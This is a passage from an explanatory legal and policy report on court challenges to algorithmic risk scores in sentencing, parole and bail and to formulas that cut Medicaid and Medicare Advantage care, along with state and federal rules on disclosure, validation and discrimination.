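The result in Loomis's case is easier to defend because his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The ruling is less reassuring as a general test, because it is almost impossible to check a judge's later statement that a score made no difference. Virginia's judges could probably have given other reasons for most of their sentences too, yet the scores changed some of those sentences.

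### The US Supreme Court declines

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and in March 2017 the justices invited the federal government's views. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed that May, recommended that the Court decline. The department's lawyers argued that the score had not affected the sentence, that the courts had not established how COMPAS used gender, and that Loomis had conceded that racial bias was not at issue. They also thought the Court should wait for more rulings, since only Indiana's highest court had decided a similar question.

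The government's lawyers acknowledged that an undisclosed method could hide a flawed statistical approach that a defendant could not effectively counter with other evidence, and noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided the problem by developing public tools. They thought a secret formula might violate due process if the defendant could not see the answers behind the score, or if the score helped to set a presumptive sentence. Under Louisiana's parole law, any score other than low rules out release, which is a much more automatic consequence than any Loomis faced.

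The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 26 June 2017. A refusal sets no precedent, so the Wisconsin ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### Seeing the completed assessment

In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals considered the more modest claim that a defendant should be able to see how staff had filled in the form. John Keith Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the state's guidelines called for probation. Kansas law allowed a judge to assign him to community corrections instead of ordinary court supervision only if the LSI-R rated him moderate risk or higher, and it rated him high.

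Walls objected that he had no violent record and no drink or drug problem. His lawyer asked for the completed form and received only the cover page, which gave totals for broad areas. The trial judge held that defendants could see "diagnostic" reports, but that the term covered only medical ones.

The appeals court vacated the sentence. It held that the LSI-R was part of the presentence report, which state law entitled Walls's lawyer to read in full, including each question, answer and score. It also found a due process violation, because the judge had to rely on the score and Walls had no chance to dispute it. In the Wisconsin case, by contrast, the court had found that the score carried little or no weight.

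The order excluded the publisher's proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. The exclusion matters less for the LSI-R than it would for COMPAS, because anyone with the completed LSI-R form can add up the points and dispute an interviewer's opinion about, for example, a defendant's friends. The decision is unpublished, which limits its force as precedent, but it offers a practical minimum, which is that defendants should see the answers used to score them so that they can correct any errors.

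### Iowa's missing objections

Iowa judges have ruled on several risk scores without deciding whether any was accurate. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018) summarises the appeal of a man whom one sex-offence tool rated high risk and another rated average. The state's court of appeals had ruled in his favour because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorised the use of such tools at sentencing.

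That court had also ruled for the defendant in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in 2018. Guise had pleaded guilty to burglary under an agreement in which prosecutors recommended a suspended sentence and probation. His presentence report had one sentence on the Iowa Risk Revised (IRR), the state's own tool, which recommended intensive supervision, not prison. The judge gave Guise's risk level as a reason for rejecting the agreement and sentenced him to up to ten years in prison. Guise therefore had better evidence than Loomis that a score had affected his sentence.

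The supreme court nevertheless upheld the sentence because his lawyer had not objected at the hearing. The justices also could not decide whether the lawyer had been incompetent, since the record contained almost nothing about the tool. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) notes that the court decided *Gordon* and a third case, *Buesing*, in the same way on the same day.

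Justice Brent Appel agreed with the result in Guise's case but warned trial courts against accepting a conclusion without statistical context. He compared such conclusions to the FBI's "bullet match" testimony, in which experts for years linked bullets to a particular source without explaining how many other bullets would have matched. He asked whether the IRR counted arrests that did not lead to convictions, which Iowa judges may not hold against a defendant directly. Appel thought that by 2017 a competent lawyer should have known the main objections to risk tools.

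In *State v. Headley* (2019) the Iowa Supreme Court held that state law authorizes judges to consider risk-assessment tools at sentencing. Evan Headley had received up to 18 years for burglary, domestic abuse assault and probation violations after two tools rated him at elevated risk. State law tells judges to consider "all pertinent information", and the court held that the tools qualified because "on their face" they appeared to predict future conduct. It did not examine whether they actually did. By that standard, a score with no predictive value would be admissible if the form reporting it described it as a forecast, at least until someone objected. The Iowa Court of Appeals relied on *Headley* in 2020 to reject nearly identical claims from another defendant.

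Even a law that calls for a validated tool has not led the courts to test whether the tool is valid. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Alan Martin* describes how a man convicted of robbery argued that the IRR was not the "validated risk assessment" the statute called for. The court of appeals held that it could not review the tool's validity because Martin had not put enough evidence on the record. The Iowa Supreme Court took up the case in September 2023.

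### Release before trial and on parole

Due process protects a person only when the government is taking away liberty that the law recognises. A prison sentence always takes away such liberty, but denying parole may not. The Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz v. Inmates* (1979) that prisoners have no constitutional right to release before a valid sentence ends, unless state law gives them a legitimate expectation of it.

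People who committed their crimes as children are in a stronger position, because the Supreme Court has held that some of them must have a meaningful opportunity for release. In *Flores v. Stanford*, New York prisoners serving life terms for crimes committed under 18 sued the state's parole board, partly over its use of COMPAS. In 2021 a federal court allowed their expert, Cynthia Rudin, to examine confidential COMPAS material under a protective order, despite its developer's objection. Such an order lets an expert test a formula without making it public, so a score can be challenged even if its formula is a trade secret. But defendants awaiting sentence seldom have the time or the legal powers to demand evidence that lawyers have in a lawsuit lasting years.

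In *Henderson v. Stensberg*, a Black prisoner in Wisconsin challenged COMPAS as racially biased. Such claims face another obstacle, because showing that a practice affects one race more than another is generally not enough to prove a violation of the federal Constitution. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence despite statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia, because the defendant had not proved purposeful discrimination in his own case. Broward County's unequal error rates would therefore not prove a violation, especially since differences in base rates alone can produce them.

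Two lawsuits over New Jersey's bail reform failed without a ruling on whether its risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, was accurate. In *Holland v. Rosen* (2018), Brittan Holland, who was charged with aggravated assault and had accepted home detention and an electronic monitor, argued that he should have been able to post money bail instead. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution gives no right to money bail. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), June Rodgers sued the tool's developers after a man released by a court allegedly killed her son. The same appeals court held that the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law.

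Federal prisoners have asked judges to correct their PATTERN scores, but district courts have generally rejected these petitions, reasoning that prisoners have no protected interest in a particular risk level. That reasoning is less convincing when staff miscalculated the score than when the prisoner objects to the formula. Staff made many scoring mistakes before the Bureau of Prisons automated the process, and a wrong risk level can keep a prisoner from using earned credits.

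### Who has to prove that a score is accurate

Together, the sentencing rulings give defendants some control over how judges use a score but very little say in whether it is good enough to use.

| Case | What the court required | Evidence that the tool was accurate locally |
|---|---|---|
| *Malenchik* (Indiana) | Other evidence must support the sentence | None; research from elsewhere was enough |
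| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Other factors must support the sentence, and reports must carry warnings | None; judges must be told that it did not exist |
| *Walls* (Kansas) | The defence must see the questions, answers and scores | Not at issue |
| *Guise* and *Headley* (Iowa) | The defence must object at sentencing and supply evidence | Not examined |

Courts have practical reasons for this restraint. Sentencing hearings are short, the rules of evidence are relaxed, and judges are poorly equipped to settle disputes between statisticians, so a full trial of the tool in every case would be unworkable.

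But accuracy does not have to be proved again for each defendant. Wisconsin's corrections department had the records to run a validation that would have answered the question for everyone the state scored. Under Iowa's approach, each defendant's lawyer has to recognise the problem before sentencing, find an expert and obtain data that the state controls. The expense falls on the side least able to pay it, and a lawyer who succeeds may help only one client.

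## Health algorithms that limit benefits, and the lawsuits against them

In Idaho, 16 adults with developmental disabilities sued on behalf of about 3,600 people over a formula that set their home-care budgets, whereas defendants who dispute a risk score usually do so alone. A federal judge found the formula too unreliable to satisfy due process. None of the appeals courts in the sentencing cases found this of a risk score. The judge also ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 while the case was still going on.

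The budgets came from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which states run under federal rules. People in Arkansas sued over a Medicaid formula that set their hours of home care. Medicare is the federal programme mainly for people over 65, and older people have sued two insurers that sell its private alternative, Medicare Advantage.

### How an assessment becomes hours or days of care

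These formulas turn information from a visit or a medical file into an amount of care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes each step of Idaho's process. An assessor met the person and a relative or guardian, then filled in a six-page inventory of needs. The choices for using the toilet, for example, were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. Software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. The table shows the first steps for a woman identified as K.C., for 2011 to 2012.

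| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting sum | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Her age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Her living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

Other additions and subtractions followed. If the total had stayed at $30,168, she could have bought about 29 hours of care a week at a hypothetical $20 an hour. If an assessor had changed one rating and reduced the total by $4,000, she would have lost nearly four of those hours. The judge noted that a few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

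Idaho built the formula partly from past Medicaid spending on people's care. The formula therefore probably shared a weakness of the hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it would have underestimated the cost of supporting people who had received too little care.

Other tools forecast days of care rather than dollars. Suppose an insurer has records of 200 past nursing-home patients who resemble a new patient in diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. They stayed 17 days on average, and 80 of them stayed longer. A nurse can sensibly use the 17-day forecast to order a walker or arrange help at home. But if the insurer stopped paying on day 17, it would cut short the care of two in five such patients.

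### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho told participants about reduced budgets in July 2011. Courthouse News reports that the state had lowered the benchmark budget from $54,965 to $24,476. The smaller figure matches K.C.'s starting sum, so additions for her needs could offset some of the cut. The letters did not explain the reductions, and the court restored the earlier budgets while the case continued. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the notices were inadequate. According to Willamette Law Online's summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a notice must give the reasons for the agency's intended action.

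The plaintiffs' lawyers had meanwhile investigated how the state built the formula. State staff began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nobody in the state's systems. Some of the rest were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. Nobody asked why at the time, but a later analysis found that the other 265 lacked assessment data. The judge put the loss at 66% of the original sample, but it was 79%, since only 733 of the 3,512 records were used. The judge's figure seems to leave out the 1,300 records discarded first.

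Idaho replied that the final sample was big enough. Dawes's rough rule of 15 to 20 cases per input supports that claim, since 733 records would be enough for about 35 to 50 inputs. But the state's own analyst found that the sample substantially underrepresented the area around Caldwell, and he blamed a change in record-keeping.

State officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 people. Idaho answered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but the judge pointed out that this could be true even if some participants' budgets were too small. The estimate was rough because the state had never counted how many budgets were too small. It also had not recalculated the formula each year, although it knew this was necessary. A programme manager testified that the state had meant to test the formula but stopped on legal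 advice once the lawsuit began.

The best evidence of error came from a staff review that the state had since abolished. Reviewers raised 62% of the budgets that people asked them to reconsider. People whose budgets had obvious errors were probably the most likely to ask, so the share of all budgets that were too low may have been much smaller.

### Why the formula failed due process

The judge decided what procedure the state owed participants by weighing three factors set out by the US Supreme Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): what the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards; and the cost to the government. Because the formula was bound to get some budgets wrong, it mattered a great deal whether participants could get them corrected.

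Few participants could appeal without help. Officials could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the agency had defined that phrase. Officials gave no reasons when they refused. About 39% of participants had no guardian, and 859 of those people did not live with a close relative. In 2009, the state had stopped paying service coordinators to advocate for participants' unmet needs. A coordinator testified that none of her clients could appeal without help and that most could not read the notice.

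Participants also could not use the main evidence against a wrong score. Assessors recorded people's abilities and behaviour in a 20-page booklet, then copied and added up the scores by hand. The state would not let participants copy the questions or answers or use them at a hearing, and the publisher argued that copying would harm its sales and encourage coaching. The judge held that the risk of error outweighed these concerns and suggested a protective order to limit who saw the material. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court let a company's formula stay secret, but the comparison is imperfect because the Idaho dispute concerned access to a person's own assessment, and Loomis had seen most of his.

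The judge ruled that the formula's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving the formula and testing it regularly, defining "health and safety", giving participants access to the booklet, and finding each of them a competent representative. He did not require the formula to be perfect, and he left the two sides to work out the statistical fixes because their experts disagreed.

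The judge rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the budget limits discriminated on their face against them compared with people in institutions or people with other disabilities, because he found that every programme has limits. He left open whether cuts would put particular plaintiffs at serious risk of having to enter an institution. A partial settlement gave participants and the public the right to inspect the state's budget formulas and data.

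Replacing the system has taken much longer. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the 2016 settlement required a new system, that Idaho had not put a fair one in place, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master (an outside official) to speed up the work. The ruling forced the state to admit a problem it could have found by testing, but the ruling could not supply the missing data or a better formula.

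### Arkansas's home-care hours

Until 1 January 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. The state's Department of Human Services then switched to a computer formula. According to Justia's summary of a state Supreme Court ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the plaintiffs alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours of help a week to about 32. The average probably overstates the effect on the whole programme, since the people who lost most had the most reason to sue.

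The state had a reasonable argument for a formula, because two nurses may give similar people different amounts of help. But a programming mistake affects everyone with the same condition, not just one patient as a nurse's mistake does. The Verge reported in 2018 that the litigation had revealed two such mistakes. The software company had used a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems, and it had miscoded cerebral palsy, which changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly by lowering them.

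The courts ruled on procedure. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) describes the federal case brought by Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, and others. Judge D. Price Marshall held that the state had not adequately notified people of its new way of setting Medicaid hours. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, a hearing officer had already overturned the cut to another recipient's hours, Ledgerwood's, for the same reason.

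Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court in 2017, arguing that the department had also adopted the formula without first telling the public. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred cuts to the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

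The plaintiffs' victory in Arkansas was easier to get around than the one in Idaho. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule, which a legislative committee approved the same week. Griffen held the department in contempt of court, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding in 2019. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in a dissent that the department had presented no evidence to justify an emergency and appeared to have circumvented the judge's order. A ruling that an agency skipped a procedural step can merely delay a formula, because the agency can complete the step and reinstate the formula unchanged.

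### nH Predict and Medicare Advantage

The best-known insurance cases concern nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary bought in 2020. Insurers use naviHealth to manage care for patients who have left the hospital but still need nursing home care or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as estimating, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain and where similar patients went afterwards.

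The family of Gene Lokken and other customers sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and Humana customers filed a similar suit in Kentucky the next month. Both groups allege that the insurers let the tool's forecast override doctors and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. They also allege that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials. UnitedHealth denies this figure. Even if it is accurate, it would not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong. If an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 20 people appeal and 18 win, the reversal rate is 90%, but it is unknown how many of the other 980 refusals were wrong. Such a high rate would still be good evidence of a problem among the appealed cases.

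Patients who win an appeal may still not get the care. Sharon Merkley, a plaintiff in the Humana case, alleges that the company denied her the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal.

Humana calls the central allegations "categorically false" in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint planning document for the case. Both companies say that only physicians deny care, and that they do so without the tool. UnitedHealth adds that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not deny it, while about 122 physicians review cases that may be denied. It acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care. So even by the company's account, the forecast can influence when a physician is asked to consider ending payment.

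### What the judges allowed in 2025

Medicare law hinders these lawsuits by normally requiring people to finish a four-level appeal process before suing, and by displacing state laws on subjects that federal standards cover. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused the UnitedHealth plaintiffs from finishing their appeals. They alleged that nobody could finish because the company kept issuing new denials and paid the few claims that got near the end, and the judge had to assume at that stage that this was true. Patients who went without care in the meantime could also suffer harm that later payment would not undo.

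The judge, John Tunheim, then dismissed five of the seven claims because deciding them would mean judging matters that Medicare already regulates, such as whether a denial was reasonable. He let the other two proceed because they rested on the company's promise that its "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) was more favourable to patients. Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings reasoned that most of the claims were about whether customers received the individual assessment by medical professionals that they had paid for, so customers could seek compensation for overpaid premiums without proving that any denial was wrong. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) lists the claims she allowed.

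| | UnitedHealth, Minnesota | Humana, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 13 February 2025 | 15 August 2025 |
| Claims that survived | Breach of contract, breach of good faith | The same two, plus unjust enrichment and fraud |
| Position in 2026 | Plaintiffs' request to sue as a class due by 31 December; trial possible from December 2027 | Both sides still producing documents in May; joint request in July to change the timetable |

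The UnitedHealth dates come from Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In March 2026 the court also ordered UnitedHealth to disclose records about its claims process, including any on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The company had argued that the tool's design was irrelevant to a contract dispute. UnitedHealth Group still denied the main allegations and opposed treating the customers as a class in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September.

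Neither judge has ruled on whether nH Predict is accurate, and the surviving UnitedHealth claims may never require such a ruling, because they concern whether physicians made every decision, as promised, or software replaced them. The company could therefore win even if the forecasts were poor, or lose even if they were excellent.

### Why benefit cases went differently

The appeals court in the Idaho case held that participants had a property interest in their benefits, so the state could not reduce them without due process. Anyone could see a cut by comparing this year's budget with last year's. A convicted defendant also has a great deal to lose, but usually has no right to a particular sentence within the legal range. Loomis could not point to a shorter sentence that he had lost because of the score.

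An agency that cuts benefits must also explain the cut. When Idaho reduced a person's budget because its formula produced a smaller number, the state had to explain what had changed in the person's assessment. Participants had to plan within the limit the formula set, and the hearing officer had no power to change it. When a formula determines the result, an official cannot easily claim that the result would have been the same without it. A criminal sentence, by contrast, can stand on its other reasons even if the risk score was flawed.

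The Arkansas plaintiffs also argued that the state had not properly consulted the public before adopting its algorithm, as agencies usually must before adopting a rule. A related argument about sentencing tools succeeded only briefly in Iowa, in *Gordon*.

The type of lawsuit also affects how easily people can challenge an algorithm. One Idaho case covered everyone in the programme, the judge could stop the cuts while it continued, and the state had to pay for the investigation of its own formula. By contrast, a criminal defendant's lawyer has to find an expert in time for a single hearing.

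The fact that a formula decides the outcome seems to help a challenger mainly when the law also protects what the formula takes away. John Walls won in Kansas even though his was a criminal case. His stricter supervision, much like the Idaho budgets, depended on a score that the person affected could not check. Louisiana's parole rule also lets a score decide, but prisoners generally have no right to parole that they could defend in the same way.

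Even a defined benefit may not be enough for a lawsuit to succeed. In *Haaland v. Presbyterian Health Plan* (2018), a federal judge in New Mexico dismissed a suit over a denial of Medicare Advantage coverage because the plaintiffs had not finished their appeals. They alleged that the plan had refused care because of the patient's age, but the judge held that the motive made no difference, according to Midpage's summary, *Haaland v. Presbyterian Health Plan*. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes in *Preemption and Exhaustion Requirements Thwart Medicare Advantage Plan Members' Ability to Hold* that members who finish their appeals can sue only the federal health department, not the insurer. Patients who cannot afford the treatment may never finish their appeals.

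The UnitedHealth and Humana plaintiffs avoided the result in Haaland by alleging that the insurers blocked the appeals and broke a written promise about who would decide. Their cases now depend on whether the tool advised the decision-makers or made the decisions itself, which is also what separated Loomis from Walls. If the documents support the companies' account, the insurers can argue, as Wisconsin did about Loomis's judge, that a person made the decision for other reasons. The plaintiffs can respond with evidence that criminal defendants seldom have, such as training materials, rules for disciplining staff, and the timing of thousands of denials compared with the dates the tool forecast.

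## Laws and agency rules on accuracy, bias and disclosure

In 2019, three years after a judge ruled against its Medicaid formula, Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically opening bail tools to public inspection. Other rules on risk scores and coverage software require officials to test a tool, consider more than its score or avoid discrimination. Few laws require testing, though it would have exposed more of the known failures than any other requirement.

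### Open formulas

Under Idaho Code's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2026), all documents and data that a builder used to create or validate a tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. According to the privacy group EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), defendants can review every calculation behind their own scores, and builders cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. The law took effect on 1 July 2019 and remains in the state code. It names no agency to enforce it, so a defendant, researcher or reporter has to ask for the records.

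Idaho Statutes' *Pretrial risk assessment tools* defines the term to include only tools that estimate risk in order to recommend bail or conditions of release. It excludes scores for sentencing, prison placement and parole. A similar law would have let Eric Loomis see the weights behind his COMPAS score only if it had covered sentencing.

Illinois gives defendants a similar right. Its Pretrial Fairness Act, which abolished money bail in September 2023, requires a court that uses a risk tool to give the defence lawyer the scoring system and the information behind the result. The defendant may then challenge the tool's validity.

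Publishing a risk-assessment formula helps only if someone checks it. A public defender with a bail hearing that afternoon has no time to do that, but one researcher's test of a published formula can help defendants across the state.

### Evidence that a tool works

The bill first introduced in the Idaho Legislature (2019) would have barred bail algorithms until the state had shown them to be free of bias against any legally protected group, and would have required a public validation report. The sponsor wrote in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the bill would also have made the source code public. The final law kept the disclosure rules but dropped the requirement to show that the algorithms were free of bias.

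The dropped duty would have been hard to meet because, when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool is always biased by at least one measure. A workable version would have specified the measure and the largest gap allowed.

The Idaho Supreme Court later added its own testing rule in *In Re* (2024). Since 1 January 2025, judges have been able to consider only the two bail tools that the court has approved, the Public Safety Assessment and Virginia's pretrial tool. Judges must stop using either one if it isn't validated locally by 2030 and every five years after that. By contrast, federal prisons still use PATTERN even though the First Step Act's yearly reviews of it are overdue.

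Five years is a long wait, though, because until 2030 Idaho judges could be interpreting the scores using Kentucky's rearrest rates even if their own counties' rates are much higher, as Pierce County's were. The order also sets no minimum accuracy and does not define "locally". A single statewide study would have enough cases but could hide differences between counties. In California, a 2019 law, SB 36, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the studies.

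The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, approved a revised *Model Penal Code: Sentencing* in 2017. It allows state commissions to build risk tools into sentencing guidelines once the tools prove "sufficiently reliable". It also directs commissions to identify unusually low-risk people who would otherwise face prison, much as Virginia's tool does, so that judges can give them lighter sentences. The code has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, and it sets no numerical threshold for reliability.

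Federal advice is not binding either. In December 2024 the Justice Department published *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, a report that President Biden had ordered. It covered risk assessment along with face recognition, forensic analysis and predictive policing, and recommended testing, human oversight and openness. President Trump revoked Biden's order the next month.

The newest guidance comes from a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research group. The task force announced five principles (Council on Criminal Justice, *National Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Guiding Principles*, 2025) and a guide for agencies deciding whether to adopt a tool (Council on Criminal Justice, *National Task Force Releases New Framework*, 2026). *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces three worked examples from September, including one on classification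 tools in state prisons. The task force treats a tool's data inputs and the agency's capacity for oversight as central questions. Michigan announced its prison classification pilot less than three months later without explaining what information the tool uses.

RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), written for the same task force, warns that officials often govern very different tools as if they were one technology. A law aimed only at "AI" could miss a points table that staff add up by hand, even though it can keep someone in prison just as effectively. Idaho's definition avoids this by covering any pretrial process that scores factors to estimate risk.

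### Rejecting scores altogether

California nearly based its bail system on risk scores. SB 10, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in August 2018, would have abolished money bail and had local agencies classify defendants as low, medium or high risk. Bail companies gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 voters rejected the law by about 56% to 44%. Human Rights Watch also opposed it, partly because of the scores, so the vote against it included both people who wanted to keep money bail and people who wanted to abolish it in a different way.

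The Pretrial Justice Institute had promoted risk tools for years but withdrew its support in February 2020, concluding that tools built on data from unequal policing could not be part of a fair bail system. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* instead sets conditions for any jurisdiction that uses them, including independent validation and a right for the defence to inspect and challenge the tool. It also recommends stating forecasts as the chance of success. A Kentucky defendant with a new-arrest score of 5 would be described as having an 80% chance of no new arrest instead of a 20% chance of one, which is mathematically equivalent but might affect a judge differently.

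### Looking beyond the score

Illinois forbids judges to deny pretrial release solely because of a risk score and requires them to decide each case individually. Defendants can enforce this by appealing a detention order. A judge can usually satisfy the rule by citing another reason, a weakness it shares with Wisconsin's limits on COMPAS. It would still prevent a system like Louisiana's, in which any risk rating other than low makes a prisoner ineligible for parole.

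A 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk-assessment tool, and the commission spent most of the next decade revising drafts that critics called unfair to Black defendants. The version it adopted in 2019 suggests when a judge should seek a fuller report on the defendant, instead of recommending a sentence. Reducing the score's influence met some of the objections, but judges then largely ignored the tool.

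The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has applied a similar rule to private Medicare Advantage plans since January 2024. Insurers must judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) allows an insurer to use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but not to end payment on that prediction alone. If the software predicts 17 days, the insurer can schedule a review for day 17, but it can stop paying only after reassessing the patient and finding that they no longer need that level of care.

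CMS also requires insurers to publish any internal coverage criteria on a website without a paywall, and bars software from applying unpublished ones. In a fast-track appeal over ending care, the insurer must prove its decision was right. These duties are close to what UnitedHealth says it already does with nH Predict, so their value depends on whether CMS checks how staff actually use the forecasts.

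Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, argues that the rules focus too much on procedure before a decision and give CMS too few means of enforcement. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating the process. This timing does not prove that software caused the refusals. Ziegler also cites a federal study estimating that 13% of the denied prior-authorisation requests it examined met Medicare's coverage rules. This estimate is a better guide to the overall error rate than appeal results because it does not depend on which patients chose to appeal.

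A letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) cites a much higher figure from the health department's inspector general, a 95% reversal rate for denials of post-hospital care. Both figures could be true of the same insurer if few patients appeal. Ziegler proposes more public data on denials and more specific refusal letters, which would help wrongly refused patients more than another rule about how the insurer should decide.

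CMS has not tightened the rules on software since. It proposed further limits on artificial intelligence but left them out of its 2026 rule, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *CMS Releases CY26 MA Part D Policy and Technical Changes Final Rule*.

Some states go further for the insurers they regulate. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires insurers to review their software's accuracy periodically. Texas has barred automated systems from making adverse coverage decisions since September 2025. State insurance regulators enforce these laws, but federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so they give little protection to the customers suing UnitedHealth and Humana.

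### Rules against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a rule under that section (Federal Register 2024) has required hospitals, insurers and state programmes to make reasonable efforts to find tools supporting patient care decisions that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, notes that the duty covers paper flowcharts as well as software.

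The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but not its section on tools. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

This duty would not have covered the hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the tool did not use race and its bias came from predicting cost. The rule's general ban on discrimination could still apply, but a hospital would first have to discover the bias by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

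CMS briefly required Medicare Advantage insurers to make a similar comparison, by income and disability instead of race. Each year they had to analyse how prior authorisation affected those groups and publish the results. Becker's *CMS finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D rule* reports that the agency has dropped both requirements.

Colorado also scaled back its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement that companies assess their systems' impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It still requires transparency, notice, record-keeping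 and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026).

The law that replaces the Colorado AI Act covers health care, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, and the state's attorney general must write the disclosure rules by then. A patient could learn that software had influenced a company's refusal, but the company would not have to check whether the software treated some groups worse.

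The federal government may yet override state AI laws. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* notes that a White House framework of March 2026 calls for federal policy that would do so. In June, the compliance company GLACIS (2026) wrote that neither Congress nor any court had displaced these laws. Depending on its wording, an override could reach state limits on insurers' software, but it would be less likely to affect a state's rules for evidence in its own courts.

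### Taking race out of the kidney formula

In kidney medicine, officials changed a biased formula and counted the people affected, which is rare. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is called the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), and a higher number means healthier kidneys. A formula published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function.

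The adjustment mattered at treatment thresholds. Adults generally begin to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or they start dialysis. The table shows the result for a 50-year-old man with 3.6 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood.

| Formula | If recorded as Black | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21.5 | 18.6 |
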